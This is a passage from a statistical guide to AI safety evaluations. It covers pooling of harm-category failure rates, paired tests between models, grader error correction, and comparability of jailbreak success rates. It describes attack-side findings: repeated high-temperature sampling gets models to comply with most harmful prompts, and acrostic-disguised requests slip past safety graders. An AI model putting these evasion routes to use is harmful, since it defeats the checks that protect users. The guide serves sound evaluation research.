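| Harm area | StableLM: own rate | StableLM: partially pooled | Command: own rate | Command: partially pooled |
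|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child abuse | 15% (3/20) | 17% | 20% (4/20) | 10% |
| Illegal items | 45% (9/20) | 39% | 5% (1/20) | 10% |
| Physical harm | 0% (0/20) | 7% | 10% (2/20) | 10% |
| Scams and fraud | 35% (7/20) | 32% | 5% (1/20) | 10% |
| Suicide, self-harm, eating disorders | 20% (4/20) | 21% | 10% (2/20) | 10% |

The estimate of 7% for StableLM on physical harm is much more believable than 0%, given how the model did elsewhere.

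Partial pooling moves the estimates for small categories further toward the overall rate. With the same real variance, the estimate for a StableLM area with 5 prompts would keep 38% of its distance from the overall rate, while the estimate for an area with 200 prompts would keep 96%. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), a paper on when to end an evaluation early, recommends partial pooling partly because stopping early on some prompts leaves uneven sample sizes.

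The same calculation applies to the 14 categories in Wang and colleagues' study. About 85% of the variance between the category means appears to be real. Partial pooling would reduce the gap between government decisions and health consultation from 0.43 to about 0.37, which is a fairer estimate because the two categories were chosen for being extreme.

Step 4 is the weak point of the method because five areas give little information about how much areas vary in general. For StableLM, the share of the distance to keep could plausibly be anything from about 20% to 97%. A full Bayesian model accounts for this uncertainty instead of relying on a single value.

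The UK AI Security Institute has published software for such models, which Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, describe. For success or failure in several domains, the core of their model is

x_c ~ Binomial(n_c, p_c), with ln(p_c/(1 − p_c)) ~ Normal(μ, σ)

where x_c is the count in domain c out of n_c, and p_c is its true rate. The logarithm of the odds can take any value, so a normal distribution can describe it without producing rates below 0 or above 1. The model estimates μ, the typical level, and σ, the spread between domains, along with the individual rates. A small σ means strong shrinkage.

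With few prompts, the result depends largely on the prior for σ. In the published example, 95% of that prior lies below about 0.2, and at a failure rate of 23%, a spread of 0.2 is less than four percentage points. The example has enough data to outweigh the prior (1,257 coding items and 6,768 reasoning items), so the estimated accuracies of 47% and 84% are close to the raw ones. With StableLM's 20 prompts per area, an approximate calculation using the same priors lowers the estimated failure rate for illegal items from 45% to about 25%. Copying the priors along with the method could therefore hide real differences between areas.

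Luettgau and colleagues also state that their approach needs no correction for multiple comparisons, because one model estimates all the parameters simultaneously. Simultaneous estimation alone isn't enough, because a single model that gives each category its own independent uniform prior reproduces the separate Bayesian intervals exactly, along with their false alarms. Shrinkage is what reduces the false alarms. For example, Command's 20% on child abuse stops looking alarming once shrinkage lowers the estimate to 10%. This protection is only as good as the model's assumptions about how categories vary.

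### Mixed models for individual prompts

Keller and colleagues apply a similar idea to individual test items, using generalised linear mixed models that treat the items' difficulties as draws from a common distribution. NIST's summary of their report describes results for 22 language models on three capability benchmarks. When the assumptions fitted, the mixed models gave estimates of generalised accuracy similar to those from simpler methods, with narrower intervals. Mixed models rely on more assumptions than a plain average, but they also provide some ways to check those assumptions.

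Mixed models can also separate differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. The 22 language models averaged roughly 83% on both reading small tables and judging whether arguments are logically valid. On the table task, results varied more between questions but were more consistent on each question. Two harm categories with the same failure rate could differ in the same way, and a developer would find it easier to fix one where all the failures come from a couple of prompts. Telling such categories apart takes repeated runs, or several models if the aim is to study the prompts rather than a particular model.

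### Can shrinkage hide a real weak spot?

Partial pooling can hide the exceptions that safety evaluations are meant to find. Suppose that experience with other categories suggests a typical failure rate of 5% with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. A model fails on 5 of 20 child abuse prompts, and its true failure rate in that category is 25%. The formula above gives an estimate of about 10%. A developer who saw only that estimate might put off fixing the problem.

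Defenders of partial pooling can reply that for every category where the high count is real, there are likely several where it is luck, and that shrinkage makes the estimates more accurate on average across all of them. Shrinkage also decreases as the number of prompts grows. With 50 failures in 200 prompts, the estimate in this example would be 21%. And when the spread between categories is estimated from the results, an unusually high count increases that spread and is therefore shrunk somewhat less. If a model had 5 failures in one SimpleSafetyTests area and none in the other four, the method in the table would estimate 21% for the weak area.

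Accuracy on average is little help if partial pooling gets the most important category wrong. Whether to pool that category depends on whether there was reason, before the results came in, to expect it to differ from the others. Partial pooling treats categories as exchangeable, meaning that only their counts distinguish them. That may be plausible for fraud and illegal items. But developers often train specifically against child abuse material, so pooling that category with the others is harder to defend, and an evaluator could leave it out.

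The evaluator can also run both analyses. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), which compares novices with access to language models against novices with only the internet, fitted its five tasks both independently and with partial pooling, then chose the pooled version based on how well it predicted held-out data. A safety benchmark should still report the raw counts next to the pooled estimates, so that readers can see how pooling changed the rate in each category.

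Luettgau and colleagues propose treating performance as equivalent when one estimate's interval lies entirely inside another's. This could hide a high failure rate in a small category, because its interval is wide enough to contain many others. The interval is 3.6% to 62.4% for 1 failure in 5 prompts and 5.5% to 17.4% for 10 in 100. Under the rule, the two would count as equivalent even though the small category's true rate could be 60%. Showing equivalence requires a stated margin, such as five percentage points, and enough prompts to exclude larger differences.

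### Category sizes and the overall score

When categories have different numbers of prompts, the overall failure rate depends on how the evaluator combines them. Let w_c be the weight of category c, with all the weights adding up to 1. Then

overall rate = Σ w_c × x_c/n_c

SE = √(Σ w_c² × p̂_c(1 − p̂_c)/n_c)

where p̂_c = x_c/n_c. The ordinary x/n gives each category a weight proportional to its number of prompts, which often reflects nothing more than how easy the prompts were to write.

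Suppose that a benchmark has 80 fraud prompts and 20 child abuse prompts, and a model fails on 4 in each category. By prompt count, the overall rate is 8/100 = 8%. With equal weights it is (5% + 20%)/2 = 12.5%. The standard error rises too, from 2.6 to 4.6 percentage points, because the smaller category now contributes half of the score. (Like the Wald interval, this standard error is too small when a category has few failures, and zero when it has none.)

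In the *HiBayES* example, the reasoning items outnumber the coding items by more than five to one. Accuracy averaged over all items is about 78%, whereas the midpoint between the two domains' accuracies is about 66%. Luettgau and colleagues prefer the midpoint, and their model estimates it with an interval wide enough to span both domains. They argue that averaging the domain scores directly wouldn't give a reliable standard error. Whether that is true depends on the quantity being estimated. For the average of these two particular domains, the formula above works and gives a standard error below one percentage point. Their much wider interval suits a claim about domains in general, but two domains provide little evidence for such a claim.

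SimpleSafetyTests has the same number of prompts in each harm area, so its overall failure rate in effect weights the areas equally. By that measure Mistral, with 49 unsafe responses, is slightly safer than Wizard-Mega, with 50. If the suicide, self-harm and eating disorders area counted double, Wizard-Mega would be safer, with a weighted failure rate of 46% against 50%. Weights could instead reflect how common each kind of request is in real use, or how much damage a failure would do. These two approaches can give very different results, since the worst harms are often rare. An evaluator should fix the weights before seeing the results and also report the unweighted counts.

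### AILuminate and its larger categories

*AILuminate*, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, is also single-turn but has far more prompts. It covers 12 hazard categories, including violent crimes, child sexual exploitation, privacy and specialised advice. According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, version 1.1 has over 24,000 prompts per language, with 12,000 public prompts for practice and 12,000 private ones for the official test. That averages 1,000 prompts per category in each set, although the categories may differ in size.

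If a harm category has 1,000 independent prompts and 10 failures, the Wilson interval runs from 0.5% to 1.8%. That is 50 times as many prompts as a category in SimpleSafetyTests has, and enough to distinguish a 1% failure rate from a 5% one. If many of the prompts are variants of each other, the interval should be wider.

AILuminate grades systems on five levels, from Poor to Excellent, by comparing them with a reference system. A system is Poor if it gives more than three times as many violating responses as the reference, and Fair if it gives more than 1.5 times as many. MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard* describes the reference for version 1.0 as several of the best openly available models with up to 15 billion parameters. MLCommons also applies the scale to individual hazards.

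Comparing a system with a reference reduces one of the problems with the SimpleSafetyTests areas. If the fraud prompts are unusually difficult, the reference will also fail on more of them, so the ratio of the two failure rates partly cancels out the difficulty. But a grade doesn't give the failure rate, and a system can get a good grade on a hazard because the reference does badly there.

Even 1,000 prompts per hazard don't remove the multiple-comparisons problem. Suppose the reference system fails on 10 of 1,000 prompts in every hazard, and another system has the same true failure rate of 1%. In a given hazard, the second system has about a 5% chance of 16 or more failures, which is more than 1.5 times the reference's count and means a grade of Fair or worse. Across 12 hazards, it has roughly a 45% chance of at least one such grade. With only 20 prompts per hazard, the ratios would be too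 noisy to use. If the reference failed once, another system would be graded Fair with two failures and Poor with four.

### Presenting category results

Every cell should contain the count and the number of prompts, as in "4/20", because "20%" looks the same whether it comes from 5 prompts or 5,000. Intervals help too, though a table with many of them should have a note on whether they are ordinary 95% intervals or corrected for the number of categories. The categories should stay in a fixed order. If they are sorted by failure rate, readers will remember which one came last, even when the differences are due to chance.

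For Command, a report could say:

- 10 of 100 responses unsafe: child abuse 4/20, illegal items 1/20, physical harm 2/20, scams and fraud 1/20, suicide, self-harm and eating disorders 2/20.
- These counts do not show that the failure rate differs between areas (exact test, p = 0.63), and they are too small to rule out large differences.

The four failures on child abuse are still worth following up, given how serious the harm is. An evaluator could write 200 new prompts in that area. If Command failed on 40 of them, the interval would be 15.0% to 26.1%, and if it failed on 20, it would be 6.6% to 14.9%. The follow-up could therefore usually tell a 20% failure rate from a 10% one. The original 20 prompts should stay out of that calculation because their results led the evaluator to choose child abuse, so including them would bias the new estimate upwards.

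## When is a difference between two failure rates evidence of a difference in safety?

With a cautious system prompt, Command's unsafe responses on SimpleSafetyTests fell from 10 to 1, while Dolly v2's rose from 69 to 73. Whether changes like these are due to chance depends partly on which prompts got a different result, and the totals don't show that. If two rates come from different studies, it also matters whether they measure the same thing.

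### Comparing prompt by prompt

Some prompts draw failures from many models and others from almost none. If an evaluator happens to write unusually tempting prompts, the failure rates of all the models go up together. Comparing two models on each prompt separately removes much of this shared luck. For models A and B, every prompt falls into one of four cells:

| | B fails | B passes |
|---|---|---|
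| **A fails** | a | b |
| **A passes** | c | d |

If models A and B both fail a of the n prompts, only A fails b, and only B fails c, their failure rates are (a + b)/n and (a + c)/n. The difference is (b − c)/n, so only the discordant prompts, where one model fails and the other passes, affect it.

The exact McNemar test treats each discordant prompt as a coin toss. If either model is equally likely to be the one that fails, b follows a binomial distribution with b + c tosses and probability 0.5. The two-sided p-value is twice the probability of a count at or below the smaller of b and c, capped at 1.

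Suppose a developer tests a model before and after an update, and failures fall from 20 to 12 out of 100. The table shows two ways this could happen.

| | Update only removes failures | Update removes some and adds others |
|---|---|---|
| Both versions fail | 12 | 6 |
| Only the old version fails | 8 | 14 |
| Only the new version fails | 0 | 6 |
| Neither fails | 80 | 74 |
| Exact McNemar p-value | 0.008 | 0.12 |
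| 95% interval for the reduction, in points | 2.3 to 14.5 | −1.0 to 17.1 |

Both columns have the same failure rates, but only the first column is good evidence that the update helped. A test that ignored the pairing would give p = 0.12 for both.

*Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) explains that pairs with the same result under both measurements carry no information about a difference. This is true of whether a difference exists, but not of how large it is. In a worked example in *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026), a new method fixes eight of 20 cases and breaks one, giving a p-value of 0.039 and a gain of 35 percentage points. With the same eight fixes and one break among 2,000 cases, the p-value would still be 0.039, but the gain would be 0.35 percentage points.

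Many evaluators approximate the exact test by comparing (|b − c| − 1)²/(b + c) with a chi-square distribution. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) switches to the exact test for fewer than 25 discordant pairs. It's simpler to use the exact test every time, as *MameLoshnLM* (2026) does with a single line of SciPy.

The same model can give different answers to the same prompt, so discordant prompts aren't by themselves evidence of a change. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), Claude Opus 5 rejected 9 of 18 flawed items in one run and 8 of 18 in a retest, but its verdict changed on seven items. A developer who looked only at the items that got worse after an update could find several even if the update had no effect.

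The test assumes that the prompts are independent and that each model has one result per prompt. If a set contains several paraphrases of each request, the evaluator should calculate one difference per base request or use Miller's clustered version of the paired standard error. If each prompt is run several times, the evaluator can compare the two models' failure rates on each prompt.

Few papers in this field use any statistical test. Machado, Macedo and colleagues (2025), in *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations*, looked at 40 papers that report how often attacks on models succeed and found statistical tests in four. Their own analysis, however, uses an unpaired test to compare responses to the same prompts.

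### Why overlapping intervals don't show equality

In the update example, the first column of the table gives strong evidence that the versions differ, even though their separate Wilson intervals (13.3% to 28.9% and 7.0% to 19.8%) overlap a good deal.

Overlap is a poor test even without pairing. Two Wald intervals overlap whenever the rates differ by less than 1.96 × (SE_A + SE_B). The standard error of a difference between independent rates is smaller than that sum:

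SE of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

If two failure rates have the same standard error, their difference is significant at the 5% level once it exceeds about 2.8 times that error, but their 95% confidence intervals overlap until the difference reaches about 3.9 times the standard error.

Pairing widens the gap between the two criteria. Miller shows that if the scores on the same questions have correlation ρ, then

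paired SE = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2ρ × SE_A × SE_B)

With equal standard errors and ρ = 0.5, a difference of 1.96 standard errors is significant, which is half the difference needed for the intervals to stop overlapping. He calls this a "free" reduction in variance because it takes no extra questions. But it requires the results for individual prompts, which many publications leave out.

### An interval for the paired difference

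For small datasets, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval for the difference that models the pairing. An interval of the difference plus or minus 1.96 paired standard errors relies on the central limit theorem. In their simulations, intervals based on that theorem contained the true difference too rarely on small datasets, whether paired or not.

Newcombe's interval is an alternative without a prior, and it builds on the Wilson intervals. Write L and U for each model's Wilson limits, p̂ for its observed rate, and D for p̂_A − p̂_B. The limits are

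lower = D − √((p̂_A − L_A)² + (U_B − p̂_B)² − 2φ(p̂_A − L_A)(U_B − p̂_B))

upper = D + √((U_A − p̂_A)² + (p̂_B − L_B)² − 2φ(U_A − p̂_A)(p̂_B − L_B))

where φ is the correlation between the two models' failures:

φ = (ad − bc)/√((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

A continuity correction makes the interval slightly wider. If ad − bc is positive, the correction subtracts n/2 from it, or sets it to zero if the result would be negative. If either model has no failures, the method sets φ to zero. The intervals in the update table come from this method.

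### Three comparisons from SimpleSafetyTests

Vidgen and colleagues share the models' responses only on request, so their paper doesn't show which prompts had different results in the two configurations. But the failure totals limit the p-value, which is lowest if one configuration's failures include all of the other's and highest if the two have as few failures in common as possible.

**Command, from 10 failures to 1.** The remaining failure either was one of the original ten or was new.

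- If it was one of the ten, nine prompts improved and none got worse, so p = 2 × 0.5⁹ = 0.004. The interval for the reduction is 3.1 to 16.4 percentage points.
- If it was new, ten prompts improved and one got worse, so p = 2 × (1 + 11) × 0.5¹¹ = 0.012. The interval is 2.6 to 16.5 points.

The reduction is significant at the 5% level either way, even though the two Clopper-Pearson intervals (4.9% to 17.6% and 0.03% to 5.45%) overlap slightly. Overlapping intervals therefore do not rule out a significant difference.

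The result is less secure if Command is one of 15 models that the evaluator tested for an effect of the system prompt. A Bonferroni correction would then require p < 0.0033, and Command's p-value is slightly too high even in the better case. The correction isn't needed if the evaluator had planned from the start to test only Command. Zephyr-β's fall from 36 to 17 has a p-value of about 0.01 at worst and far below 0.001 at best, depending on which prompts changed. Wizard-Mega's fall from 50 to 15 remains significant after the correction whichever prompts changed.

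Dolly v2's increase from 69 failures to 73 is not statistically significant, whichever prompts changed. The evidence for a real change is strongest if all 69 original prompts still failed and four more also failed, which gives p = 2 × 0.5⁴ = 0.125. If 27 prompts improved and 31 got worse, p is about 0.69.

If two models each answer the same prompts once and their published failure totals differ by five or fewer, the difference can't be significant at the 5% level under a two-sided exact McNemar test, however many prompts there are. The test uses only the prompts that one model fails and the other passes. If there are five such prompts and the same model fails them all, p = 0.0625; with six, p = 0.031.

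Dolly also shows why it is risky to use the simple interval, which is the difference plus or minus 1.96 paired standard errors. In the most favourable case, this interval runs from 0.1 to 7.9 points, which excludes zero even though the p-value is 0.125. Newcombe's interval runs from −0.4 to 8.6 points, which includes zero.

GPT-4 failed on one prompt and Claude 2.1 failed on none, so there is one discordant prompt and p = 1. Newcombe's interval for GPT-4's failure rate minus Claude's runs from −2.8 to 5.4 percentage points. Bowyer and colleagues note that a Bayesian analysis can also give the probability that one model is better. With separate uniform priors, the probability that GPT-4 has the higher failure rate is 75%, up from 50% before the test. This evidence is too weak to justify choosing one model over the other.

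Even Command's result supports only a limited claim about safety. Command produced harmful output less often with the cautious system prompt, but it may also have refused harmless requests more often. Vidgen and colleagues acknowledge this risk but didn't test for it.

### How many prompts a comparison needs

Power is the probability that a test finds a significant difference when a real one of a given size exists. Suppose that two models have true failure rates of 5% and 10%, and an evaluator tests each on its own set of n prompts. For 80% power at the 5% significance level, the usual approximation is

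n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90)/(0.10 − 0.05)²

which gives about 430 prompts per model. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. With 100 prompts per model, the power is only about 27%. An evaluator would miss a twofold difference in failure rates nearly three times out of four.

If both models answer the same prompts, the number depends on how often exactly one of them fails. Let q be the share of such prompts and δ the difference between the rates. The formula becomes

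n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (q − δ²)/δ²

| Relationship between the failures | Only the worse model fails | Only the better model fails | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 9.5% | 4.5% | 432 |
| Partly shared | 6.5% | 1.5% | 244 |
| All of the better model's failures are shared | 5% | 0% | 150 |

The exact McNemar test needs somewhat more prompts, because it is conservative when only a few prompts are passed by one model and failed by the other. If the models' failures are unrelated, pairing doesn't reduce the number of prompts each model has to answer, though the evaluator only has to write one set. Pairing helps most when the models are similar, as two versions of the same product often are. But even if the better model never fails a prompt that the worse one passes, the true difference has to be about eight percentage points for a test with 100 prompts to have 80% power.

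In Miller's paired example, scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a correlation of 0.5 between models. He finds that detecting a three-point difference takes 969 questions, and suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. He seems to have made an arithmetic error, using 1/9 as the variance of the difference when a correlation of 0.5 halves it from 1/6 to 1/12. The corrected answer is 727 questions, which is the same order of magnitude.

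Repeating each prompt can also increase power, but only by averaging out randomness in the responses. An evaluator can estimate q, or the equivalent for repeated runs, from earlier tests. If the calculation shows that the set can detect only differences much larger than anyone expects, the comparison may not be worth running.

### "No significant difference" and equal safety

On a small enough benchmark, almost no two models will differ significantly. For example, the difference between GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 is not significant, but the data are compatible with GPT-4's failure rate being five points higher, which would be a large gap between two models that rarely fail.

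Even on a larger test, the lack of a statistically significant difference doesn't justify reporting that two models perform equally well. On the 268 questions of *DRBENCHER* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that look up facts and calculate with them, Claude Opus 4.6 answered 20.1% correctly. This was significantly higher than GPT-5.2's 10.6%, but not significantly higher than Llama 4 Maverick's 17.9% (p = 0.155). The second result leaves open whether Opus is slightly better than Llama.

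To claim that two models are equally safe, an evaluator has to say how large a difference would still count as equal. This margin should reflect the consequences of extra failures. Evaluators usually check whether a 90% interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin. The interval is 90% because the check is equivalent to two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each end. With a margin of three percentage points, two models that both fail 5% of the time would each need about 900 separate prompts for an 80% chance of passing this check. If the only question is whether an update made a model worse, the evaluator needs to check only the upper end of the interval.

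Two models with identical results may still differ in safety. Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 both had no failures, so there are no discordant prompts and p = 1. By the rule of three, they could still differ on up to 3% of similar prompts.

### Do the two rates measure the same thing?

A significant result shows that two numbers differ by more than chance, but Chouldechova and colleagues argue that published comparisons often go wrong because the numbers estimate different quantities. They study attack success rates, the share of harmful goals for which someone gets a model to comply. For a developer, this is a failure rate under attack.

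They set out two conditions that are together sufficient for a meaningful comparison. The first, conceptual coherence, is that it makes sense to compare the quantities the two rates are meant to estimate. The second, measurement validity, is that each reported rate measures its intended quantity well.

An estimand in their framework has several parts:

- a definition of what counts as success for the attacker;
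- a distribution of harmful requests;
- the conditions, such as what the attacker knows and can change;
- the aggregation rule, which turns results for individual responses into one result for each request.

In practice, a grader applies the definition of failure and a prompt set represents the distribution of prompts. Even with a perfect grader and perfectly sampled prompts, a comparison of two failure rates can lack conceptual coherence, like a comparison of two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on another. Adding patients would make both survival figures more precise, but it wouldn't make the comparison fair.

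A 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues reported success rates against Llama 2 13B Chat of 89% for its own attack method and 31% for an established one. For the new method, the researchers collected 392 responses to each prompt and used the one that a scoring model rated most harmful, but for the established method they collected only one response. If a prompt has a 1% chance of producing a harmful response on each attempt, the chance of at least one in 392 attempts is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. The gap between 89% and 31% could therefore come largely from the different number of attempts.

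The two conditions are sufficient but not necessary. A comparison that violates one of them can sometimes still support a conclusion if the direction of the bias is known. For example, when the estimands differ because one method gets more attempts, the extra attempts can only raise its share of prompts with at least one success. If the established method had achieved the higher rate with its single attempt, the conclusion that it was more effective would have been safe.

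### One-shot and best-of-K rates

A one-shot rate counts one response per prompt. A best-of-K rate counts a prompt as a failure if any of K responses to it fails. Chouldechova and colleagues tested how much of Huang and colleagues' result came from the difference between the two rates.

They used the same 100 prompts, from a set called MaliciousInstruct, and two Llama 2 chat models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They tested 49 decoding settings, which control how the model picks each next word, for example by changing the temperature or limiting the choice to the most likely words. For each setting, they collected 49 responses to every prompt, or about 240,000 responses per model. They also added two higher temperatures, 1.5 and 2.0.

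For the 13B model, the one-shot rate stayed at about 20% across the settings, except at the highest temperatures. The best-of-49 rate rose as the settings allowed more randomness. Higher temperatures made the model less likely to comply with many of the prompts it had usually complied with, but gave a small chance of success to other prompts that had almost never worked. These changes roughly cancelled out in the one-shot rate, while the small chances added up over 49 attempts.

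Two settings can have the same one-shot failure rate but very different best-of-49 rates. Suppose that under one setting a model always fails on 20 of 100 prompts and never on the rest. Its one-shot and best-of-49 rates are both 20%. Under another setting, it fails 92% of the time on those 20 prompts and 2% of the time on the other 80. Its one-shot rate is still 20%, but its best-of-49 rate is about 70%.

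Chouldechova and colleagues attribute the higher success rate to the combination of random settings and many attempts, rather than to the settings themselves. This fits the 13B model well. For the 7B model, the one-shot rate rose more clearly with temperature, so the settings seem to have had some effect of their own.

They then tried repeating the 160 plain harmful prompts from Chu and colleagues' set, though some of these aren't clearly harmful. With 50 attempts per prompt at temperature 2.0, the 7B model complied at least once with 83% of them. Chu and colleagues had reported 88% for the best attack method they tested on that model, and below 60% for most of the others. The figures aren't directly comparable because the graders were different. Still, a new attack method evaluated over many attempts should have to beat plain repetition over the same number of attempts.

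The choice of rate can also reverse a ranking. A model that always fails on five of 100 prompts and never on the others has a one-shot rate of 5% and a best-of-49 rate of 5%. A model that fails 2% of the time on every prompt has a one-shot rate of 2% and a best-of-49 rate of 63%. The second model is safer if users try each prompt once, but much less safe if someone tries each prompt 49 times.

The name of a rate doesn't reliably show what it measures. Some papers use "Top-1" for the share of prompts on which at least one attempt succeeds, while others use it for the success rate of the single best attack applied to every prompt. If researchers tuned an attack on the same prompts they used to test it, the rate is also likely to be higher than it would be on new prompts.

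### Different prompts and different definitions of failure

Comparisons between harm categories can also lack conceptual coherence. Usually nobody matches the difficulty of the prompts across categories, which Chouldechova and colleagues liken to giving a novice test in one subject and a graduate test in another. A comparison does make sense if each set of prompts represents the requests that real users send in that category. It then shows where the deployed model fails more often, but not that the model is inherently weaker there.

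Prompts can also fail to represent the harm they are meant to test. In the set of 160, most of the ten prompts about political activities asked whether the model could do something, such as write campaign material for different groups. Llama 3 sometimes responded by asking for more details. If that counts as a failure, the score measures willingness to discuss the task, and a model that only says it can write the material scores the same as one that writes it immediately.

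A precise definition of failure can still be the wrong one for measuring safety. For example, graders could almost perfectly apply a rule that counts any response containing the word "hibiscus" as a failure. Failure rates from two reports also aren't directly comparable if one counts every response that isn't a refusal and the other counts only harmful content. Even with a shared definition, the grader may make more mistakes on one model's responses than on the other's.

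### What has to be held fixed

Before putting two published failure rates side by side, a reader should check that these match:

- **The prompts.** Ideally both models answered the same version of the same set. Different random samples from one large pool are acceptable, but they require an unpaired test.
- **The definition of failure.** This includes how graders treated partial compliance, garbled text and responses that a provider's filter blocked.
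- **The grading procedure**, with its accuracy checked separately for each model.
- **The number of attempts and the aggregation rule.** A one-shot rate belongs next to another one-shot rate, and a best-of-10 rate next to another best-of-10 rate.
- **The configuration**, including the system prompt, temperature and maximum response length, unless the configuration is what the evaluator wants to compare.

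Evaluators can run both models with no system prompt, which compares the models under the same conditions, or run each with its developer's recommended system prompt, which compares the products people might use. Both comparisons are legitimate, but they can rank the models differently, and a rate from one kind of test shouldn't appear next to a rate from the other.

The GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 results meet these conditions reasonably well. That comparison is coherent and simply has too few failures to be informative.

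Testing two models with the same procedure doesn't always make their failure rates comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a developer who unknowingly trains a new model on the benchmark's prompts. Repeating the test on that model no longer shows how it handles unfamiliar requests. Rates can also be comparable when the procedures differ. Measuring toxic language in Canada requires different prompts and graders for English and French, but the two rates can still be compared if they use the same definition of toxic language and each procedure measures it well.

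## How do grading errors change the reported rate?

The intervals and tests so far assume that the grader labels every response correctly. When failures are rare, the grader's mistakes can easily outnumber them.

### Misses and false alarms

A grader can miss a failure or flag a response that isn't one. Its sensitivity (Se) is the share of true failures that it flags. Its specificity (Sp) is the share of all other responses that it passes. If the true failure rate is p, the flagged responses consist of the failures that the grader catches and the harmless responses that it flags by mistake:

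observed rate = p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp)

Suppose that a model fails on 2% of prompts, and that the grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 97%. Out of 10,000 responses:

- 200 are failures, of which the grader flags 180 and misses 20;
- 9,800 are not failures, but the grader flags 294 of them;
- the grader flags 474 in total, an observed rate of 4.7%.

The observed failure rate is more than twice the true rate, and 62% of the flagged responses are harmless. Specificity matters most here because almost all the responses are harmless. A model that never failed would still have an observed failure rate of 3%.

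Adding prompts narrows the interval around the wrong value. The table uses the expected number of flagged responses at each size.

| Prompts | Flagged | 95% Wilson interval | Chance that the interval contains the true 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 2.2% to 11.2% | 48% |
| 1,000 | 47 | 3.6% to 6.2% | under 1% |
| 10,000 | 474 | 4.3% to 5.2% | practically zero |

The bias can go either way. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that it changes direction where the two kinds of error cancel out. For a failure rate, this happens at

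p = (1 − Sp)/((1 − Se) + (1 − Sp))

which is 23% for the grader in the example. It overstates failure rates below 23% and understates those above.

### Correcting the observed rate

An evaluator who knows the grader's error rates can solve the first equation for p:

p = (observed rate + Sp − 1)/(Se + Sp − 1)

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, from a 1978 paper on screening tests for disease. In the example, it gives (0.0474 − 0.03)/0.87, or 2%. The denominator is Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose flags are unrelated to harm. When J is small, the correction magnifies any error in the numerator.

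The corrected rate can be negative. If the grader flags two of 100 responses, the formula gives (0.02 − 0.03)/0.87, or −1.1%. When the true rate is 2%, about one in seven sets of 100 prompts gives a result below zero. A negative result means that false alarms alone could easily explain the flagged responses, so the evaluator should report an estimate of zero with an upper limit. Lee and colleagues likewise cut their intervals off at 0 and 1.

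### How accurate are safety graders?

Vidgen and colleagues compared five automatic graders with their annotators' labels for the 3,000 SimpleSafetyTests responses. Overall accuracy ranged from 45% for a moderation prompt from Mistral to 89% for a new prompt to GPT-4. Perspective API, a widely used toxicity filter, scored 72%. But only 608 of the responses were unsafe, so labeling every response safe would have scored 80%, higher than Perspective.

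The separate error rates are more informative. The GPT-4 prompt labelled 95% of unsafe and 88% of safe responses correctly, and Perspective 18% and 86%. If those rates applied equally to every model, the two graders would be expected to flag these numbers of responses:

| Model | Unsafe according to people (of 100) | Flagged by the GPT-4 prompt | Flagged by Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.1 | 0 | 12 | 14 |
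| GPT-4 | 1 | 13 | 14 |
| Command | 10 | 20 | 14 |
| Dolly v2 | 69 | 69 | 17 |

The GPT-4 prompt would give an almost exact failure rate for Dolly but a badly wrong one for the safest models. In practice, it may have made fewer mistakes on those models, since a short refusal is easy to recognise. Errors also varied by harm area. LlamaGuard, Meta's safety classifier, detected only 1% of the unsafe responses about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders, so its count for that area would have been meaningless.

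Those graders are now old, but newer tests still find substantial errors. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, from May 2026, compared a GPT-4o-mini grader with human labels on 200 responses. The grader missed 13 of 112 unsafe responses and flagged one of 88 safe ones, which gives a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 99%. The paper concludes that its harm rates are slight underestimates for every method, but the formula above gives an underestimate only when the true rate is above about 9%. At a true rate of 2%, the reported rate would be 2.9%.

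Published error rates can also have the wrong denominator. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) reports a false-positive rate of 3.7% and a false-negative rate of 9.6% for its grader. These match 10 and 26 errors out of all 270 responses that experts checked. The formula requires dividing false positives by the number of safe responses and false negatives by the number of unsafe ones, which gives about 13% for both. An evaluator who put 3.7% into the correction would leave most of the false alarms in the corrected rate.

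Responses to disguised requests are harder to grade. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked graders against 6,442 human-verified samples from tests with deliberate attacks and found them only slightly better than chance on average. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) tested seven graders on 35,508 responses to reworded Chinese prompts. For prompts disguised with acrostics, the graders caught between 0.7% and 13.8% of the unsafe responses. Both results show that a grader validated on one kind of prompt can fail on another, though neither transfers directly to blunt prompts like those in SimpleSafetyTests.

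Even a very accurate grader may not be accurate enough to measure failure rates near zero. Neuwinger and colleagues graded all responses with a single model and reported a harmful-output rate of 0.4% for Qwen3.5-27B on translated prompts. A grader with 99.6% specificity would produce the same rate for a model that never failed.

### Why accuracy and kappa don't settle the bias

Many papers validate a grader by reporting its agreement with people, often as a kappa, which adjusts for agreement by chance:

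kappa = (agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

Cohen's kappa compares two graders, and Fleiss' kappa can compare more. The three SimpleSafetyTests annotators agreed unanimously on 92% of responses, so any two of them agreed on about 94%. About a fifth of the labels were "unsafe", so two annotators would agree about 68% of the time by chance. Fleiss' kappa is therefore 0.83, which is conventionally considered very strong agreement.

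Neither measure distinguishes misses from false alarms. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 responses are failures and that three graders each make 20 mistakes:

| Misses | False alarms | Accuracy | Cohen's kappa | Reported rate (true rate 5%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
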